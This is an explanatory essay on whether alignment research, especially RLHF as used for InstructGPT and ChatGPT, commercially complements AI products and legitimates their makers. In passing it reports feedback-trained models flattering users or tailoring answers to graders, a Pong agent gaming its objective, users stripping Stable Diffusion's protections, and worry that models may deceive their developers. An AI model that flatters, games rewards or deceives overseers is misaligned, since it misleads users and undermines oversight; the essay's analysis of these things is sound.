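# Alignment research as a commercial complement to AI products, and whether it legitimates the companies that sell them

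## What does it mean to say that alignment research and AI products are complements?

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend, both now and when the systems are far more capable. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes two early statements of this aim, both concerned with future systems. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. Soon afterwards Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Much of the work now concerns chatbots and other systems that people already use. It includes making a system follow its user's wishes but refuse requests that society regards as unsafe.

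The companies that sell these systems do much of the research themselves, and they are very large. In June 2026, Anthropic led the field, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, while Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Axios thought Anthropic could be one of three American companies to go public that year at more than $1 trillion, which no company had done before on an American exchange. By October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, according to newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

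Economists call two goods complements when people buy more of one as the other gets cheaper: cheap printers sell ink. Alignment research seldom has a price or a buyer of its own, since companies build the results straight into their models. The word therefore needs a slightly looser sense here. A complement is a good that raises the value of another when people use the two together. There is an exact test for this as well. Write *V*(capability, alignment) for what a product is worth. Capability and alignment are complements if

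*V*(high, high) − *V*(high, low) > *V*(low, high) − *V*(low, low),

in other words, if alignment adds more value to a capable system than to a feeble one. That seems right for language models. A model that can do a lawyer's research is worth much more if it follows instructions, and a model that can barely finish a paragraph gains little from good manners. Rearranging the terms gives the mirror image: extra capability is worth more to a company whose systems behave well. This second reading is the one that troubles people in AI safety, because it means that alignment research raises the return on making AI more powerful.

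### Nielsen's argument

The best-known version of this worry is in Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). Nielsen is a physicist at the Astera Institute and has written a book on neural networks. He knows the industry fairly well, having taken part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, though he declined any further involvement with the company.

Nielsen's main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay quickly picked up racial slurs and Holocaust denial from the people who talked to it, and it became a public embarrassment. If ChatGPT had behaved like that, Nielsen writes, AI would still be getting small mentions deep inside the *New York Times*. He then compares alignment techniques with the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so without those systems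 there would be no nuclear threat. Practical alignment work likewise makes AI systems attractive to customers, dependable enough for other firms to build on, profitable for investors and acceptable to governments. Nielsen calls such work "extremely accelerationist". Acceleration, in this debate, means getting more capable AI built sooner, whether through investment, talent or know-how.

Both comparisons are imperfect. Tay was much less capable than ChatGPT as well as worse behaved, and a perfectly polite Tay would not have started an investment boom, so its failure doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's success came from alignment. It does fit the idea of complements rather well, because capability and good behaviour were each of little value without the other. A bomb that explodes at random is useless to everybody, whereas a chatbot that sometimes insults people may still be useful to a programmer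 who doesn't mind the insults. Alignment can therefore add more or less to a product's value, depending on the customer. Nielsen himself later pointed to a partial exception, xAI's chatbot Grok. xAI uses much the same safety techniques as OpenAI and Anthropic but tunes them differently, perhaps to reach users who like to think of themselves as edgy, or perhaps because Elon Musk will accept a commercial loss to change social norms.

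In the 2023 essay, Nielsen also argues that people in AI safety are mistaken to treat "capabilities" and "alignment" as separate kinds of work, because most concrete alignment work also makes systems more capable. He adds that safety measures are easy to remove. He imagines a soup with 123 ingredients that is deadly if any one of them is off by more than one per cent, so a village that depended on it would soon be poisoned. His real example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose early releases had some protections that users quickly learned to remove. If he is right, alignment research speeds up AI and adds rather little safety.

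### Four steps

Nielsen's essay runs through these claims quickly, and the effect on a company's reputation gets only the remark about governments. With that part filled in, and with the conclusion that critics of the field might want to reach, the argument goes like this:

1. Alignment work makes AI systems more useful to customers and more acceptable to everyone else.
2. More useful and acceptable systems bring their developers more revenue and investment.
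3. The money speeds up AI, and the good behaviour of the products makes the developers look responsible.
4. Researchers who sincerely want AI to be safe therefore cannot avoid contributing to both effects.

The chain can break at any point. It may never start, because some alignment research concerns hypothetical future systems and doesn't change any current product.

Even if a new technique does make chatbots better, it may not increase revenue. If the inventors publish the technique and every developer adopts it within a few months, no single firm can charge extra for it, and customers may receive the whole gain as better service at the same price. The industry as a whole might still grow, depending on how many new customers the improvement brings in.

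More revenue speeds up progress only where a shortage of money is holding it back. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic still had $131 billion of its $141 billion on hand, so an extra billion earned by a more polite chatbot might have sat in the bank. But the company had committed to spending several times that sum on computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. Alignment research can't be credited with bringing in investors who would have put their money into AI anyway. Revenue also doesn't always reflect a good reputation, since plenty of people buy from companies they don't trust.

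Even if alignment research has accelerated AI and improved the companies' reputations, it does not follow, as the last step claims, that every safety researcher must take part. Some could work on governance, or on problems that no customer will pay to have solved. Nielsen recommends this in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he suggests that researchers ask whether their work concentrates power in the AI companies or strengthens the rest of society, above all its governance and defences. But he expects that as AI supplies more of the world's ingenuity, people who work on governance or defences will come to rely on AI models, and so will strengthen the companies that sell them. He writes that he struggles with this problem and asks readers for ideas, which is the closest he comes to saying that there is no way to avoid helping the companies.

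### Three conclusions

People who accept most of the chain can still draw quite different conclusions from it:

- Alignment research has a side effect: it helps to sell AI, and so speeds it up and makes its developers look better.
- The side effect outweighs the benefit.
- The side effect is unavoidable.

Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence. A side effect could be unavoidable but trivial beside the good that the research does. It could also be ruinous and easy to avoid, in which case the remedy is for researchers to do something else. Evidence that alignment helped to sell chatbots supports only the conclusion that the side effect exists.

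Nielsen has moved between these positions. In 2023 he said that the side effect was real but was torn about how much it mattered. He described an "alignment dilemma" in which researchers can either do practical work, arguing that nothing else gives humanity a chance of building safe systems, or avoid it, arguing that it hastens a probable disaster for little or no gain in safety. By 2025 he believed that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong. His most recent statement, *Which Future?* (2026), uses a calmer term, "market-supplied safety", for safety work that companies have their own commercial reasons to pay for. He believes that nearly all of the leading developers' technical alignment work also serves their business goals.

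Whether the side effect outweighs the benefit depends partly on how harmful it is to develop AI faster. Faster development may be harmful because safety researchers need time with each generation of systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use a system of any given capability in their safety work. Fierce competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger (2023) rejects the opposing argument that a slowdown would let computer hardware pile up, so that AI would leap ahead dangerously once development resumed. He expects a far bigger leap when developers stop waiting for people to discuss results and make decisions, and let AI systems improve themselves in a loop.

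It depends even more on what one fears. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the destructive power that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would put into the world, whoever controls it. Aligning one company's system does little about that danger when an army or a criminal group can build another or strip the protections from a copy. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control will weigh things differently. Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, argued to him that a single system might come to dominate everything, in which case its alignment would matter enormously. Nielsen answers that alignment is necessary, but that the market will always pay for plenty of it, so one more researcher adds little. That answer seems good only for the kinds of alignment that the market does pay for.

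### An invented example

A small calculation makes the mechanism easier to see. All the figures in it are made up.

A company could release a chatbot that would earn $0.02 per session after running costs. Occasionally a session would end in a harmful failure, costing the company $10,000 in compensation, legal fees and lost business. If failures occur at a rate *p* per session, the expected profit per session is 0.02 − 10,000*p* dollars. Releasing the chatbot is therefore profitable only if *p* is below 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or 2 failures per million sessions.

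The rate starts at 10 per million. The alignment team, working honestly and well, cuts it to 1 per million, and the company then sells a billion sessions.

| | Before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million sessions | 10 | 1 |
| Expected cost of failures per session | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Expected profit per session | −$0.08 | +$0.01 |
| Sessions sold | 0 | 1 billion |
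| Harmful failures | 0 | 1,000 |

Every session is ten times safer than it would have been, but there are now a thousand harmful failures instead of none, and the company makes $10 million.

Krueger calls the general form of this pattern the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge well before anyone can trust it. The problem is worst for catastrophic risks, because a company that earns a billion dollars by taking a small risk of killing everyone keeps the money while the whole world shares the risk.

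This result depends, however, on whether the company would release the chatbot without the research. If a failure costs the company only $1,000, release is profitable at any rate below 20 failures per million sessions. A chatbot with a rate of 10 per million would therefore already be on sale, and a billion sessions would produce 10,000 failures. The same research would cut that to 1,000, reducing total harm instead of increasing it. In general, the number of failures is the number of sessions multiplied by the failure rate, so a tenfold cut in the rate reduces total harm unless it also causes use to rise at least tenfold. The extreme case is a product that would not be used at all without the research.

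A thousand failures may also be acceptable, since a billion sessions presumably did people some good. If the company's $10,000 per failure covers all the harm, the product is worth more than the damage, and customers and victims together are better off. If instead each failure does $50,000 of harm, mostly to people who get no compensation, the harm averages $0.05 a session while the company earns $0.02. Release is then a net loss to society unless users get at least $0.03 of benefit per session beyond what the company earns.

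Economists have studied a closely related effect called risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts the standard case, Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers drove more aggressively after laws made seatbelts compulsory, which undid part of the protection. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to companies competing to build AI. In its model, a company can get a more capable system by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A breakthrough in safety makes every level of performance less risky, and the companies respond by pushing performance further to beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web version of the model, points out that this response can wipe out the safety gain completely. Small improvements may do nothing for overall safety until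 alignment becomes so easy that companies reach the limit of the performance they can achieve, after which further improvements do reduce risk. Safety research reduces risk most reliably when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already at that limit and can't respond by pushing performance further.

In the model, a safety breakthrough can increase total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation thinks such an increase is highly unlikely in practice. The thousand failures in the invented example come from a product that was previously off the market. The example therefore fits chatbots, which are already on the market, less well than a new kind of product that a company is holding back because it misbehaves.

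### The alignment tax

The idea of an "alignment tax" seems at first to contradict the claim that alignment research and AI products are complements. The tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer, and people in AI safety have long worried that companies will refuse to make that sacrifice. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) call it the "safety tax" and model competing developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster, but it takes money away from performance, which raises a developer's chance of winning. Developers who wouldn't bear all the harm from a disaster are therefore inclined to spend too little on safety.

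The tax can be negative, when the safer system also performs better, and alignment research is then plainly a complement to the product. But the research can be a complement even when the tax is positive. Suppose the improvement in the invented example came from a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers for misuse, and that running it cuts earnings from $0.02 to $0.018 a session. The company has paid an alignment tax of ten per cent, but it still makes $0.008 a session on a product it could not otherwise have sold. The tax measures only what safety takes away from a product already on sale, so it omits the value of being able to sell the product at all.

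Krueger dislikes the expression because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. He thinks talk of a negative tax is also misleading, because many of the costs of safety lie in assurance, which means knowing that a system is safe. For example, he expects that having a person check an AI system's decisions will become extremely expensive. A technique that improves a chatbot's answers may carry a negative tax without reducing that expense.

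### Legitimation and safety-washing

In the reputational half of the argument, legitimation means making an organisation or activity seem acceptable to the public, staff, investors or governments, whether or not anyone intends it. It differs from safety-washing, which means presenting work as safety work, or overstating it, to gain an undeserved reputation.

The company in the invented example could truthfully announce that its alignment team had made each session ten times safer. People who hear this may reasonably think better of the company, become more willing to work there and feel less need for a law. That would be legitimation by real work, without deception. If the company instead announced that its research had cut the harm from its chatbot by nine-tenths, that would be safety-washing, because the harm rose from nothing to a thousand failures. A journalist with the figures could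 expose that claim. Legitimation is the harder problem for a sincere researcher because the announcement is true and there is nothing to expose.

In practice the boundary is less clear, because people disagree about what counts as safety. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, in an opinion piece for the research programme AlgoSoc, argues that attempts to program safety into models provide only a "safety veneer". He thinks harm arises from how models interact with people, other technical systems and their wider surroundings, so he considers the phrase "safe frontier model" a contradiction. On that view, a company overstates its case whenever it calls a model safe, however good the research behind the claim. Its marketing department can be safety-washing even when its researchers are sincere and describe their results accurately, because the test is what somebody claims for the work.

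Anthropic shows how hard it is to classify real cases. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (JJ Lansing, 2026) describes support for safety and regulation as part of the company's brand. The company says it builds a technology it considers dangerous because powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. A critic could suspect safety-washing. But Mowshowitz found that in its prospectus for investors, the company treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business matter and played down how much it would be willing to pay for safety, even though a reputation for safety might have been worth a lot of money there.

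## How did training on human feedback make language models sellable?

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a text. They show it an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. This process doesn't reward the model for helping anyone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it listed other questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. These outputs are sensible predictions,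 since on the web one writing exercise often follows another, but they are useless as answers.

Skilled users got better results by rewriting a request as the start of a document that the answer would naturally complete. For example, they might write the opening of a conversation with a clever and friendly AI assistant and let GPT-3 continue it. Finding a good opening took work even for experts. Two of the paper's authors held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for the text that would best make GPT-3 follow instructions. Programmers could put up with this, but a mass-market product couldn't require it of its users.

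Training the model to imitate good answers helps a lot but has weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that imitation treats an invented fact and a slightly odd word choice as the same kind of error. It also teaches the model to copy bad examples along with good ones.

### The method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. OpenAI's 2022 version, which produced the InstructGPT models, had three stages.

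The first step was supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. Paid labellers wrote good responses to prompts, the requests users type in, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Labellers ranked answers instead of marking them out of ten because *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had found that people compare things much more consistently than they score them.

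A second model, the reward model, then learned to predict the labellers' choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a labeller will prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / [exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))]

The gap between two chess players' ratings likewise gives the chance that one will beat the other. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

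Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*_w is the answer the labeller preferred, *y*_l is the other one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller did prefer A. If the labeller preferred B, it is 1.31, and training will push the two scores closer together or reverse them. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI fixed the scale by giving the labellers' own demonstrations an average score of zero.

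The finished reward model predicted its labellers' choices about 72 per cent of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (about 73 per cent).

In the last stage the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No human judged these answers, which is why the method is affordable: people teach the reward model once, and it then gives as many verdicts as the training needs. The quantity to maximise was not quite the score itself, however, but

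*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π_RL(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*)].

Here π_RL(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_SFT(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model from the first stage gives it. The second term penalizes drifting from that first-stage model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that had become a thousand times more likely lost 0.02 × ln 1000, or about 0.14 points.

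The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty is weak. A little optimisation against the reward model improved their summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually people disliked the summaries that the reward model scored highest. By keeping the model near its starting point, the penalty keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on and stops it from giving the same kind of answer to everything. Too strong a penalty prevents learning. In InstructGPT, labellers gave poor ratings both when β was 0 and when it was 2. The penalty can't correct the labellers' own tastes, though, and feedback training has since produced models that flatter their users or tailor their answers to whoever is grading them.

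### From backflips to summaries

The method came out of research on AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote the 2017 paper together, and it did not involve language. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which was better. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, taught a simple one-legged robot to do backflips. A good backflip is hard to define in a formula or to demonstrate by steering the robot, but easy to recognise. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score, on a set of standard robotics tasks. It was also cheap, as the researchers estimated that a typical game needed about $36 of human labour at the American minimum wage and about $25 of computing.

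"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives two reasons for training on human feedback. Many useful tasks have no obvious score, and AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from human values. The researchers hoped that powerful systems could one day serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals." Their experiments produced a small example of the second problem. When they collected all the human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, one system learned to play Pong without losing points but also without trying to score, which led to very long rallies.

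Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, later explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that he had never thought RLHF would be enough to control very advanced AI. People can't reliably judge the consequences of what such a system does, and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. He wanted to work on remedies, such as using AI to help people with the judging. But most of the researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. He intended RLHF to prove them wrong and get work on the remedies started.

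This plan had a built-in commercial side effect. To study how a system that learns from human judgement fails, researchers first had to build one that worked, and a system that does what people like is close to the definition of a good product.

Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, without much success. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to work on it in 2018, and a first version for language models followed in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team produced its 2020 summarisation paper. By Christiano's account, the paper made the method look ready for production.

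In that paper, Stiennon and colleagues used almost 65,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Judges preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posters themselves 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent.

The gap overstates the advantage of feedback over imitation. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the difference between the two methods for models with 6.7 billion parameters. More importantly, the imitating models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the feedback-trained models were trained using thousands of hours of work by carefully supervised labellers. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality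 demonstrations for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that training on careful human judgements works better than imitating casual writing, but not how well imitating careful writing would have worked.

They too said they were thinking of the long term. A summary that invents a fact is easy to catch and does little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler, more dangerous mistakes.

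### InstructGPT and its customers

InstructGPT brought the method to paying customers. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, and the company now measured its model on the work customers wanted done. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Nearly half of the requests were for generating text. Only about 18 per cent were for classifying things or answering questions, the tasks researchers had usually used to test language models because a computer can mark them.

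The labellers were about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI chose them by testing how well they spotted offensive or sensitive material and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35, almost nine in ten had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of this small group, of the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions, and of OpenAI's customers, who came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

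The instructions were also partly commercial. Labellers recorded whether each answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, and in doubtful cases they were to ask which answer they would rather get from such an assistant. OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation.

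The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. People have often misunderstood this comparison, and later arguments about the importance of RLHF depend on it. The larger model was GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. The confusion probably comes from the paper's main chart, which rates every model, including GPT-3, by how often labellers preferred it to a third model, the 175-billion-parameter version after supervised fine-tuning. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by a former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind, mistakes the larger model for that fine-tuned version. If that were right, reinforcement learning would have outdone imitation by a very large margin, which Ouyang and colleagues do not claim.

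Comparisons between models of the same size are more informative. All the models here have 175 billion parameters:

| InstructGPT against | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labellers' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
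| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The third row comes closest to isolating what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added to the demonstrations. A preference of 73 to 27 is large, but the effort was again unequal, because InstructGPT used all the rankings as well as the demonstrations.

Customers also got a more dependable product. On tasks that should draw only on a given text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was better at keeping to limits such as a maximum length. It could also answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although its training data contained little of either.

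InstructGPT's moral improvement over GPT-3 was slight. It produced about a quarter less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language, no less when the prompt didn't ask, and considerably more when the prompt asked for something offensive. It was no less biased on two standard tests, and it now answered the question about stealing from a grocery store with practical tips. Feedback training had mostly made the model better at following instructions, which suited customers but, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, also made misuse easier.

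InstructGPT also offers a rough check on whether alignment adds more to a capable model than to a weak one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, feedback training raised the share of true and informative answers from 19 to 29 per cent for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 19 to 46 per cent for the one with 6 billion, and from 25 to 69 per cent for the largest, so the gain grew with model size. These figures come from an automatic marker, which overstated the improvement, according to the paper's acknowledgements. But human markers found a similar pattern, in which the larger models improved while the smallest did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. A score on one test is a poor measure of commercial value, but these results fit the argument that alignment and capability are complements.

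The result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model points partly the other way. If a small, well-trained model can please customers more than a huge raw one, alignment can partly substitute for size. The final training of Ouyang and colleagues' largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, and they suggested that, for their customers' purposes, spending more on alignment was better value than training bigger models. For a company, the two findings are compatible, because feedback training was a cheap way to improve its current model and seemed likely to help the next one even more.

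### The measured alignment tax

Feedback training initially made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and they reduced it by mixing the original kind of training into the reinforcement learning. As well as maximising *R*, the model now had to remain good at predicting ordinary text, so the full objective became

average of *R*(*x*, *y*) over prompts and answers + γ × average of log π_RL(*z*) over passages *z* of GPT-3's original training text,

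with γ set to 27.8. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

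Mixing removed most of the drop in scores, and on HellaSwag it left the model better than GPT-3. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before. In a test on the smallest model, strengthening the drift penalty instead did not restore the lost scores, even with a hundredfold increase.

Mixing recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop, since it alone had already cut the score to 15.8. Mixing also roughly doubled the training time of the reinforcement learning stage, so OpenAI used more compute to recover some of the performance. The extra compute was small compared with what it took to train GPT-3 itself.

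Anthropic, founded in 2021 by several former OpenAI researchers, got an even better result. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that feedback training improved the company's models on almost all standard language tests and was fully compatible with training for special skills such as programming. Small models, however, became much worse at a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and about as well when given some.

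OpenAI's figures show no such trend. Before the mixing, its largest model lost more points than either smaller model on all four tests in the table. The two companies used different data and training methods, so size can't be the whole explanation. But by the spring of 2022 both had found that, with a suitable method, a large model could become far more pleasant to use and lose little or no ability. Developers no longer had much commercial reason to leave out this kind of alignment.

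### The road to ChatGPT

While OpenAI was working on InstructGPT, others were building assistants that could hold a conversation, and they too described this as safety research.

At OpenAI, John Schulman's team built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by looking things up online. According to the acknowledgements of *WebGPT* (2021), Christiano and another safety researcher, Beth Barnes, suggested the project, and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, suggested working on factual errors. As recalled in *What just happened?*, Schulman also presented it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that could check its facts would be more honest.

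Anthropic's first assistant paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), aimed for a model that would be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that highly capable general models now existed, so researchers no longer had an excuse for studying alignment only in theory or at small scale. *What just happened?* objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. This is partly true, but OpenAI had been offering customers an early InstructGPT since the beginning of 2021, so assistants of a sort were coming with or without Anthropic.

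In the company's second paper, unlike in InstructGPT, crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate exercises. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then marked the less harmful of two replies. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that a model trained on both kinds of judgement was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues also collected fresh judgements and retrained their models about once a week, which looks much like a company's routine for improving a product.

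DeepMind followed in September 2022 with Sparrow, the subject of *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow combined supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a system for retrieving evidence. Irving, who had brought the approach with him from OpenAI, led the work. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had expected it to fail because reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy a solution, but he changed his mind when he saw the results. In remarks quoted in *What just happened?*, he later said that the raw networks had not been very interesting to talk to: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The same history describes Sparrow as important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

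OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It took its question-and-answer format and much of its code from WebGPT, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. OpenAI left out WebGPT's browsing because it had been unreliable, and a researcher close to the team summed up the result as "WebGPT minus the Web." The public therefore first encountered RLHF through a product built on two projects that their makers had justified as alignment research.

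The developers of these systems disagree about what made them usable. Hassabis credits RLHF, while Christiano, who has a stronger claim than most to having invented it, gives it much less credit. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he lists other reasons for ChatGPT's success: OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it very easy to try, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thinks training the model to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

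The two accounts are closer than they look because they use different baselines. Hassabis was comparing a feedback-trained chatbot with a raw network, and his view is supported by InstructGPT, whose output raters preferred to plain GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Christiano was comparing it with a chatbot trained by imitation, where the margin was narrower. Both men assume that somebody had to turn the text predictor into an assistant, but they disagree about whether that required reinforcement learning, and so about how much difference the research on it made.

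### Feedback training now

Developers still use feedback training to help turn a raw model into a product, but people now supply less of the feedback. Anthropic began this change with *Constitutional AI*, which used human judgements to make a model helpful and an AI system's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles, to make it harmless. AI judges are cheaper than contractors and aren't limited by working hours. *What just happened?* argues that Anthropic has since handed so much of this work to AI that the company can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

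By 2025 and 2026, developers were also doing much reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics with known answers and programs that must pass a test. This training does not need a model of human preferences. Human and AI judgement still matter for work without a clear right answer, including most writing, advice and research. Alignment research has traditionally sought better ways of supervising AI on such work, and the same author expects these methods to remove the next big obstacle to making models more capable.

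## How much did that research speed AI up?

Christiano published his retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, when some people in AI safety already blamed RLHF for ChatGPT. The post defends the research and argues that RLHF barely sped AI up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. Their estimates of how much ChatGPT as a whole sped AI up range from one week to sixteen weeks. RLHF accounts for only part of that effect, and the size of its share depends on what would have happened without it.

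Christiano thinks RLHF made little difference to anyone's revenue at the time. In his view, imitation works nearly as well, and cruder tricks can fix the most obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but he thought other people would certainly have developed it by then. He also expects the progress that safety research produces by accident to be a small part of the total, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed anything up, and work in a crowded field where each extra person adds less.

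In a footnote added much later, he gives figures that he calls wild guesses. He estimates that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. By his estimate, it sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own work, including his part in training early language models, so they don't measure the effect of RLHF alone or of everyone who worked on it.

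Habryka was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That overstates RLHF's role, because ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a newer and better model. He also thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

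He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembers it, Christiano and others answered that if the obstacle were real, researchers with commercial aims would already be working on it. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano and others, points out the weakness in this argument. Before ChatGPT, few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning and the market put little pressure on them, so a valuable idea could easily go unused.

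### What $10 billion buys

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He argued that many other things had affected investment in AI, including the invention of the transformer (the design behind all these models), Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, and Google's early reluctance to build bigger language models. If each got credit on the same scale, the total would be many times the amount there was to explain.

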